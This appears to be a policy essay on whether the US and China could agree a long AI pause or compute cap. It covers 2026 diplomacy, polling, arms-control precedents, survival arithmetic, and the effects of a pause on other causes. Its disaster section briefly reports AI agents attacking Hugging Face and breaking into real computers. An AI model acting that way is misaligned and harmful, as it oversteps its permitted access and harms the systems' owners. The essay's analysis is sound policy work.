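In mid-September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). On 24 September, the morning of his Washington summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments still announced a dialogue on AI that week, along with a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House calls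 it the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because Trump prefers to call all AI super intelligence. The next exchange was due by November, according to the official texts (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails", because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would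 negotiate them. It isn't clear whether the new dialogue also held its own session.

The military understanding also lacks detail. Washington hasn't said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

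The channel resembles the secure lines between senior officials that Scher and colleagues sketched as one early step in their staged route. But neither government has publicly promised to give notice of large training runs, let alone limit them.

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about losing control of AI. He warned of it in June, and in November he told Trump that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But his government rejects a slowdown. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Chinese officials see the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei made it easier to see the idea that way when he called for slower progress but also urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies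 as large as possible, so that they would have room to slow down. China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance of AI.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Chinese firms and officials. She would begin with smaller matters, such as shared cybersecurity practices and keeping AI away from terrorists. Wang's colleague Matt Sheehan suggests that each country make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. This approach is attractive because it requires no trust, but neither country would give up anything it thought it needed to win.

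Chips are the most contentious issue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. A country that is behind may welcome a compute cap as an enforced tie, as China does in Plan A, or it may suspect that the cap would freeze its rival's lead. Beijing's statements so far fit suspicion better. The export controls also give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that no American ally supplies, which would leave inspectors with more factories to watch.

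Trump also told reporters in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. That policy would rule out the American data centers in Mongolia that Plan A relies on to deter cheating.

Leaders elsewhere are more open to international control. On 21 September, 22 of them issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call isn't binding and leaves the thresholds undefined, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also doesn't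 outright propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore signed, but according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The United States and China have most of the chips that an inspectorate would need to inspect.

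Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded an international treaty. Many Republican leaders instead cite the race with China, which House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that hurried rules would cause the US to lose. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January, but a treaty needs a president willing to negotiate it and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. For now, the administration relies on a voluntary accord with AI companies. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors might be useful under a later treaty, but the accord's published milestones do not limit training.

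A binding cap therefore looks unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Plan A places its deal in 2029, so his successor would probably make the decision.

### What voters say

Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that they would like AI to develop more slowly. In July of that year the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had YouGov ask voters whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up, and 72% chose slower and 8% faster. Support is lower when pollsters ask about a specific measure. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research, and estimated that 51% would support it and 25% would oppose it.

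In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% said either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. These two groups would disagree about whether a halt should ever end.

These polls show that a politician could propose a pause without offending most voters. They are weaker evidence that voters would accept the consequences of a pause, such as foreign inspectors in American data centers or China catching up. All three also predate the incidents of 2026. A more practical sign came in the midterm campaign, when voters of both parties opposed unlimited data center construction, according to KJZZ. They mostly objected to noise and pollution. Such local opposition can slow the growth of computing power in one country, but it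 can't limit that growth in other countries.

### How earlier agreements held up

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

| Agreement | What it limits | How parties check | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 | Nuclear weapons, for all members but five | International inspectors audit civilian nuclear material | In force after 56 years. North Korea left in 2003 and built a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
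| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Making or keeping biological weapons | No inspectorate | In force after 51 years, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Montreal Protocol, from 1989 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Governments report production and trade; scientists measure the air | In force after 37 years, with nearly all production of the main chemicals ended |
| START I, 1994–2009 | 6,000 nuclear warheads each for the United States and Russia | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections on site | Ran its full 15 years |
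| New START, 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year, plus data exchanges | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, from 2016 | Iran's enrichment of uranium | Close international monitoring | The United States left in 2018, and Iran broke the limits from 2019 |
| Restraint on germline editing | Genetic changes that a child would pass on | National laws and scientists' own norms | One known breach, in 2018 |

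The agreements that lasted usually required the strongest parties to give up little that they valued. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. START left the United States and the Soviet Union able to destroy each other. Makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could develop substitutes. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead of editing them.

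A halt on AI would require the two leading powers to give up the technology that both expect to decide their rivalry. This is the most discouraging difference between AI and the cases where agreements lasted. The difference would shrink if leaders came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, and that building one would destroy even the country that built it. So the chance of an agreement depends heavily on what leaders believe about alignment. Plan A's common ceiling would require less than a halt, much as START let the United States and the Soviet Union keep large arsenals.

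The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for enforcement. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, as a few now make advanced AI chips. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. The parties can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. A compute cap that has to be lowered as software improves would need a similar procedure, but the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the whole council to agree to an amendment.

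The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Anyone with the right instruments could detect CFC-11 in the air, but a secret training run leaves no similar trace for outsiders to measure.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for a hidden AI project. It employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a frontier AI project needs, yet Western governments learned its true size only when senior scientists defected, the first in 1989. By then, a closed state had hidden the programme's size for the 14 years since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, which is longer than Plan A is meant to last.

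Inspections help, but they can miss undeclared projects. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The inspectorate then sought wider powers, including access to undeclared sites. Inspectors had time to learn from that failure because Iraq hadn't finished a bomb. If one successful AI project could be decisive, they might not have time to correct a similar failure.

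Good inspections also can't stop a party from leaving. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when Trump withdrew the United States from the deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme in 2018. The deal was a political commitment and not a ratified treaty, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. Ratification only partly solves this, since George W. Bush took the United States out of a ratified treaty on missile defence in 2002 by giving six months' notice. Agreements can also break down over unrelated disputes. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, broke down over the war in Ukraine. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to survive a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan.

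Germline editing shows that restraint can hold without a global treaty. Many countries had already banned the practice when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But there was little demand for germline editing, and no army wanted it. By 2025 several American start-ups were raising money to edit embryos, so even this restraint may weaken once investors see a market, as they already do in AI.

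### Why rivals rarely agree to inspections

As Gan notes, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A government that lets inspectors see enough to rule out cheating may also show its rival where to strike, but if the inspectors see too little, the rival has no reason to trust the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is both safe and enough for trust, and for many weapons there may be no such level.

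Governments' fear that inspections will be used for spying can be reasonable. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Iraqi officials had complained of spying while they obstructed the inspectors.

For AI, the conflict between openness and security depends on what inspectors examine. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is, which a rival probably already knows in part. Checking the work on those chips could expose trade secrets or military uses, or let someone steal a model's parameters. The confidential methods that Baker and colleagues describe would reduce that risk, but the best of them aren't ready. A crude agreement that suspends the largest training runs and leaves those chips idle would therefore be easier to sign than one that allows some kinds of training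 and bans others. Plan A instead makes most research public, so inspections would have fewer secrets to expose, but both governments would first have to give up those secrets.

Gan leaves this security cost out of his estimate of how long a pause can last, which counts only the resources used for monitoring. Including it would make cooperation harder in his model. Even when a pause would benefit both countries, the model has a second stable outcome in which both race because each expects the other to. Early gestures are therefore more valuable than their content alone would make them, because they can change what each government expects of the other.

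Rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Both conditions would help an AI pause, which would begin with two countries. The number would stay that small only while other countries can't get the necessary chips.

### The arithmetic of lasting thirty years

Suppose an agreement has the same chance q of collapsing each year. The chance that it lasts n years is then

(1 − q)^n

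| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 11 years, as Plan A needs from 2029 to 2040 | Lasts 30 years | Average number of full years it holds, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 72% | 40% | 19 |
| 5% | 90% | 57% | 21% | 15 |
| 10% | 81% | 31% | 4% | 9 |

To have an even chance of lasting thirty years, an agreement would need a yearly risk of failure below about 2.3%. The last column is more favorable to long agreements. At a 5% yearly risk, a thirty-year halt would probably fail before its term ended, but it would last about 15 years on average. Whether that is a good result depends on what researchers do during the halt and how many chips are available when it ends.

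Past agreements are only a rough guide to which row to use. START I held for 15 years, New START for 12 before Russia suspended it, and the Iran deal for a little over two before the United States left. That is two collapses in about 29 years, or 7% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have an 11% chance of lasting thirty years. Including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol raises the total to about 122 years without adding a collapse, which lowers the yearly risk to 1.6% and raises the chance of lasting thirty years to about 60%.

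The lower figure seems the better guide to a pause between the United States and China, because the agreements behind it also limited something that armed rivals cared about. But a handful of famous cases can't support a precise rate. The sample leaves out every agreement that rivals failed to reach, and the Biological Weapons Convention shouldn't count as a success just because it is still in force.

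The risk would also vary from year to year. Any thirty-year period includes at least seven American presidential elections. If each winner had a 10% chance of withdrawing, the agreement would have a 48% chance of surviving seven elections, even if nothing else could end it. The yearly risk might fall as officials, courts and companies got used to the rules. But it might also rise as computing power grew, which is Gan's reason for putting a time limit on cooperation.

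Uncertainty about the yearly risk that an agreement ends slightly raises its chance of lasting a long time. If that risk is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, the chance of lasting thirty years is the average of 40% and 4%, or 22%. Using the average risk of 6.5% would give 13%. If an agreement had already lasted ten years, its yearly risk would more likely be 3% than 10%.

These numbers are a reason to doubt a plan that works only if governments cooperate for decades, but a much weaker reason not to sign an agreement without knowing how long it will last, provided the parties prepare for it to end.

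### Whether a disaster would change the politics

Many supporters of a pause expect governments to act only after AI has done serious and visible harm. Governments have reached agreements soon after past crises. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on mutual assistance.

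Both episodes quickly produced agreements, but modest ones. The superpowers kept testing underground and went on to build far more warheads, and the Chernobyl conventions closed no reactors. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is another quick, modest agreement. The 22 leaders who called for control of frontier models cited recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computers. So far the incidents of 2026 have led to warnings, talks and voluntary promises, but no government has limited training in response.

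Other disasters changed even less. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet members of the World Health Organization took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out of it.

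The Sverdlovsk case suggests that a disaster moves governments only if its cause is clear, and the causes of AI disasters may rarely be clear. In November 2026 a series of technology failures disrupted banks and national security systems in the United States, along with more than 18,000 flights. Cybersecurity experts thought companies had probably caused the failures by rushing to fix software flaws, which AI tools now find much faster. But the top American intelligence official described separate failures during maintenance and technical changes, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Trump replaced his cyber director and, the same week, announced the joint guardrails with Xi. The outages may have influenced him, but he also needed a result from his trip.

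A disaster could also speed up the race. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Americans blamed China for a catastrophe, many would draw the same conclusion. An accident that both governments recognised their own systems could cause would help an agreement most, because neither could solve the problem by winning the race.

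So a serious accident would probably make some agreement more likely, but to agree on a halt, officials would need a draft they could sign and inspections they had already tested. Without these, they would settle for whatever was easiest to agree on. If the last steps to superintelligence are as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, they might also have less time than the five months that governments needed for the Chernobyl conventions, which restricted almost nothing.

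## What a long pause would change for other causes

Someone who works on malaria, farm animals or climate change may worry that transformative AI will make their projects irrelevant. If AI remakes the economy in the 2030s, a programme that would produce its benefits in 2050 could be worthless, because by then AI might have solved the problem or killed the people the programme would have helped.

A pause of something like thirty years would give slow programmes time to produce results, but only if it began early enough to hold AI near its present level. Plan A would delay only superintelligence, and the rapid growth it allowed would overtake most of these programmes anyway.

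Nobody has studied how a long AI pause would affect other causes, and there is no past example. Historians have examined how rivals cooperate, and forecasters have estimated the risk of pandemics, but predictions about a particular cause are inferred from how long its projects take and what AI would otherwise have done for it.

### How the pause came about

News of a pause would also tell a funder something about the governments that agreed to it. Suppose the funder gives a 10% chance that relations between the United States and China become genuinely good. If they do, the funder expects the two countries to negotiate a pause half the time, and if they don't, 5% of the time. News of a deal then raises the chance that relations are good to

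(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

A disaster might frighten governments into a pause however they felt about each other. If it would do so 60% of the time when relations were good and 40% of the time when they were bad, the same calculation gives only 14%. These inputs are invented, but the difference between the results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. A pause that governments chose calmly is much better evidence that they could cooperate on other things than one they adopted out of fear after a disaster.

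A negotiated pause would also create contacts that other causes could use. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Daniel Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as the allies' staffs were even while Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. Officials who talk every week about data centers could also talk about laboratory accidents or nuclear alerts. But the wartime alliance broke down within a few years of victory, so close cooperation against one danger may not outlast that danger. Governments might also use cooperation on health or climate as a bargaining chip in disputes about AI.

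After a disaster, other causes would have to move quickly. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update of his book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord says Covid-19 brought a few months of unity before people divided along the usual national and political lines. He found that Britain and especially the United States spent disappointingly little on pandemic defences from the start, although many biosecurity specialists had expected governments to overspend and then lose interest. A funder hoping to use such a moment would need proposals ready beforehand, ideally ones addressing the kind of disaster that had just happened.

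A single dominant state might instead impose a pause on everyone else. Such a pause would be weak evidence of goodwill, and countries that resented it might refuse to cooperate on other matters. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that strong controls could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a pause followed by recession could make people see politics as a fight over fixed resources. Charities that depend on treaties or open borders would suffer most. Charities that could persuade the dominant government might do well, since that government could impose rules on DNA suppliers as easily as on chipmakers.

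The length of a pause is also evidence of its stability. If the yearly risk of collapse is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, a pause that has lasted 25 years has an 87% chance of being the kind with a 3% yearly risk. A 25-year programme would therefore produce its benefits mainly in futures where the great powers had kept a difficult agreement for a generation, which favours programmes that need lasting cooperation.

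### Smallpox and the Cold War

The campaign against smallpox is a good test of whether cooperation between rivals spreads from one issue to another. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the historian Erez Manela explains how the United States and the Soviet Union came to run the campaign together.

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox, and his government promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The United States, which was paying for a malaria campaign in which the Soviet Union had no role, showed little enthusiasm. For several years the programme had a yearly budget of $100,000 to $200,000 and a handful of staff.

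In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson committed the United States to eradicating smallpox. By then the malaria campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War had damaged America's reputation in poor countries. Eradicating smallpox was a cheap and uncontroversial way to repair it. A properly funded campaign began in 1967, when the disease still killed about two million people a year, and succeeded ten years later. The United States provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine.

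Some of this seems to have come from better relations. The hotline and the partial ban on nuclear tests came two years before Johnson's commitment. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, an essay from a Washington think tank, says the Cold War first prevented joint work on the disease and later encouraged it, as both governments looked for practical uses of détente.

Manela's account gives self-interest and rivalry a larger role. Both superpowers wanted influence in poor countries, and American officials told sceptics at home that health programmes would help defeat communism. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease within its borders but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year. Cooperation on disease also began long before nuclear arms control. The League of Nations helped fight typhus in Soviet Russia in the early 1920s, long before the Soviet Union joined the League.

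Rivals have worked together on disease both with and without arms agreements, so a funder should expect some of this cooperation even if AI development never pauses. A pause would be a modest reason to expect more of it.

Joint work on smallpox did little to build trust about weapons. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, the Russian virologist Lev Sandakhchiev recalls that each side suspected the other of using smallpox research for military purposes. The suspicion had some basis. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected from the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, later said the programme had produced smallpox as a weapon.

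The smallpox campaign had several advantages that other causes may lack. It cost little, exposed no military secrets and let the United States and the Soviet Union each supply something the other needed. Donald Henderson, the American who led it, settled problems with the quality of Soviet vaccine in private. Joint work against polio or on disease surveillance would have similar advantages, but inspections of biological laboratories and deep cuts in nuclear weapons would not, so a pause on AI gives less reason to expect progress on those two.

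### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

A halt would leave people at risk of pandemics and nuclear war for longer before more advanced AI could help prevent them. Existing AI models would also stay in use, including some that make biological work easier.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

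Experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The table shows how these risks would add up if they stayed the same every year, which is an extrapolation because the experts forecast only 2028.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one such epidemic in 5 years | In 30 years |
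|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% | 9% |
| AI helps non-experts, with safeguards | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |
| AI helps non-experts, without them | 1.25% | 6% | 31% |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

Safeguards that lowered the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% would reduce the chance of at least one epidemic by about four percentage points over five years and about twenty over thirty years. A funder who expects superintelligence in five years may see little value in a DNA screening law that takes three years to pass, but the same law would be one of the better investments at the start of a long pause. Safeguards on AI models would last less well, because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

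*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar estimate for attacks by one person. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The added risk equals about 12,000 expected deaths and $100 billion in damage a year. Over thirty years, that would come to 360,000 deaths and $3 trillion in damage if defences did not improve.

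Ord describes two defences that would help against almost any pathogen. One is to sequence all the genetic material in wastewater or airport air and look for anything new that is multiplying. The other is to clean indoor air with better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Equipping every school and office would take many years, so a pause would give this work more time to be useful. Clean air would also reduce colds and flu.

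Ord thinks that nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine and that the number of warheads would probably grow. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, left the field, and experts had to look for other careers. New START has since expired.

Small reductions in a yearly risk become valuable over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war were, for illustration, 0.5% a year, it would be about 14% over thirty years. Halving the yearly chance would lower the thirty-year chance to about 7%. A pause might reduce the risk of war by removing the fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. But it would also create new risks of conflict if governments threatened to bomb each other's data centers. So people who negotiate limits on nuclear weapons would have useful skills for keeping an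 AI pause peaceful.

### How long the delay pays

If the aim is for humanity to survive, delay is worthwhile for as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds to the risk from other causes.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a simpler test, in which delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other threats to humanity's survival, including synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology. This test can mislead because it compares the size of the risks instead of how they change. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and researchers were making no progress, waiting would only prolong exposure to the other risks. A short wait would be worthwhile, however, if the chance were 2% and halving every year.

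Let d be the yearly risk from everything other than AI, p0 the initial risk from AI, and r the rate at which that risk falls. If developers launch superintelligence after t years, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

S(t) = e^(−d·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

This is highest when the risk from AI has fallen to

p* = d / (d + r)

The formula resembles Bostrom's for life expectancy, but d counts only catastrophes that end humanity's prospects, and ordinary deaths drop out.

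In 2020 Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over a century. Spread evenly, that is

1 − (29/30)^(1/100) ≈ 0.034% a year

Later estimates are lower. In a 2022 tournament covered in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.01%. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that Ord gives too little support for his much higher number. His number is higher partly because he also counts disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's future.

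The table assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20%.

| Source of the other risk | Yearly risk | Best wait if AI risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if AI risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.00013% | 92 years | About 730 years |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 0.013% | 48 years | 275 years |
| Engineered pandemics, Ord | 0.034% | 39 years | 180 years |
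| All other risks, for illustration | 0.1% | 29 years | 79 years |
| All other risks, for illustration | 1% | 8 years | None |

Superforecasters' and biorisk experts' estimates of other risk differ by a factor of 100, but in the third column this changes the best length of delay by less than a factor of two. The speed of safety research matters more. If safety improves by 10% a year, most of the results fit Scott Alexander's judgement in Astral Codex Ten that the delay should last decades, not centuries. If it improves by 1% a year, the lower estimates of other risk would justify a delay of centuries.

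These waits are probably too long. Researchers might not keep cutting the risk by a tenth a year for forty years, and once they stopped making progress, more delay wouldn't reduce it further. The other risks might also grow as biotechnology spreads. If Ord's 0.034% doubled every decade, the best wait would fall from 39 years to about 24.

The third reason is that the pause might collapse. Suppose 3% of pauses fail each year, and a failure adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe because governments rush back into a race. That adds 0.3 percentage points of risk a year, about nine times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. Including this risk with the others shortens the best pause to roughly 18 years. So someone who wants to know how long a pause should last would learn more from studying how pauses end than from a better estimate of pandemic risk.

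### Climate, health and economic growth

Ord thinks climate change has become less likely to threaten humanity's survival. Emissions are heading for a level between the lower two of the four pathways scientists long used for comparison. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely.

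The ordinary damage from warming would continue during a pause. Power stations, buildings and steelworks last for decades, so choices made now would still affect emissions in the 2050s. If AI would otherwise have delivered abundant clean energy by 2035, a pause would preserve the value of much of today's slow work on emissions, which that energy would have made unnecessary. Limits on chip production would also slow growth in data centers' electricity use.

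In global health, a pause would make slow projects more valuable by postponing faster solutions. For example, a campaign might take ten years to eradicate a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, roughly malaria's toll. If AI would have provided a cure in year 12, the campaign saves 1.2 million lives. If a pause delays the cure until year 30, the campaign saves 12 million.

The campaign looks ten times better only because the pause has removed the alternative. Without the campaign, the delay would cause 10.8 million deaths. A health funder can therefore believe that a long pause greatly strengthens the case for its work and still think it is bad for its patients.

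Bostrom expects that even very capable AI would take time to lower death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. A pause would still delay those treatments by its full length. If cures reach most patients ten years after the AI that finds them, delaying that AI by thirty years also delays the cures by thirty years, except where people find them without it. A halt that allowed specialised AI for drug discovery, as the MIRI draft does, would delay fewer cures.

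Faster economic growth takes even longer to produce large benefits. A reform that raises a country's growth from 2% to 3% a year makes it 5% richer than it would have been after five years, and 34% richer after thirty. Better schools take longer still, because children have to grow up before they earn more. All of these are good investments unless AI is about to transform the economy.

Economic growth also affects safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises economists' argument that as people get richer, they become willing to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. One study suggests that the world is now advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that case, faster growth might shorten the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk at first, and a halt that caused a long recession could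 lengthen it. Spending on AI chips and data centers is now so large that a sudden stop could plausibly cause a downturn, and governments might cut foreign aid soon after.

### Farm animals

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens from industrial farms. If this rate continued through a thirty-year pause, the total would reach about 2.4 trillion.

Farming reforms are slow. The European Union decided in 1999 to ban the barren battery cage for laying hens, and the ban took full effect in 2012. Suppose a similar reform takes 13 years and then improves the lives of 4 billion animals a year. If AI transforms farming in year 15, the reform will have helped 8 billion animals by then, compared with 68 billion if a pause delays that transformation until year 30.

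Whether the pause is good for animals depends on what AI would have done without it. If AI would have ended industrial farming in year 15, the delay would leave another 1.2 trillion animals in present conditions, far more than the reform could help. If AI would have made industrial farming cheaper and spread it further, the delay would give campaigners time to change laws and attitudes first. There is little evidence for either outcome. The case for slow reform holds in both cases, because people would remain in charge of how they treat animals for decades during a long pause.

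### Saving against spending

A funder who expects a long pause could also invest the money and give it away later. The economist Philip Trammell has argued for this approach, which he calls patient philanthropy. Most people and governments prefer benefits sooner simply because they are sooner, so investors who are willing to wait can earn interest. A donor who cares equally about people now and people in thirty years can therefore help more people by investing first, as long as the cost of helping them doesn't rise as fast as the investment.

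At 5% real growth a year,

1.05^30 ≈ 4.3

so a million dollars becomes $4.3 million in today's prices. If the best opportunities get 3% more expensive each year, the money buys only about 1.8 times as much help as it would today.

Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years has little reason to save for thirty. A halt would restore the usual case for saving, but the halt has to last. Suppose the money becomes useless if it ends early. With a 3% yearly chance of collapse, the expected value of a million dollars after thirty years is

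$4.3 million × 0.97^30 ≈ $1.7 million

If the yearly chance of collapse is 7%, as the START treaties and the Iran deal suggest, the figure is about $490,000. Saving beats spending only while that chance is below about 4.8%, or about 2.9% if the cost of helping people also rises by 2% a year.

The best reason to save during a pause is flexibility. A donor who saw the pause weaken could spend the money at once, perhaps on preparing for AI, whereas a half-finished vaccine programme can't be converted to another use. This advantage depends on the warning coming early enough for the donor to act on it.

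A pause would probably reduce the wealth of donors who hold shares in AI companies, just as slow projects became more worthwhile. These donors could protect themselves by selling some shares beforehand, though they would give up part of their gains if no pause came.

### A programme that pays off in year 25

The same reasoning applies before anyone knows whether a pause will happen. Suppose 10% of futures contain an early halt that begins soon, and 3% of halts fail each year. A programme that pays off in year 25, and that AI would otherwise have overtaken, is rescued by the halt in

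0.10 × 0.97^25 ≈ 4.7%

of futures. The chance depends on how long the programme takes and how fragile the halt is:

| Yearly chance that the halt fails | Rescues a programme that pays off in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| 7% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The 10% is an assumption. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. That range shouldn't replace the 10%, because Plan A would rescue few programmes of this kind.

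If the programme could pay off only if there were a halt, it would have to do about 21 times as much good as one certain to pay off now. Most programmes would not meet that standard, though some might, such as research on a neglected disease that could eventually save millions of people.

But AI might also turn out to be slow without any agreement. If there is a 10% chance of that, and the chance of a halt is the same in the other futures, the programme pays off in

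0.10 + 0.90 × 0.047 ≈ 14%

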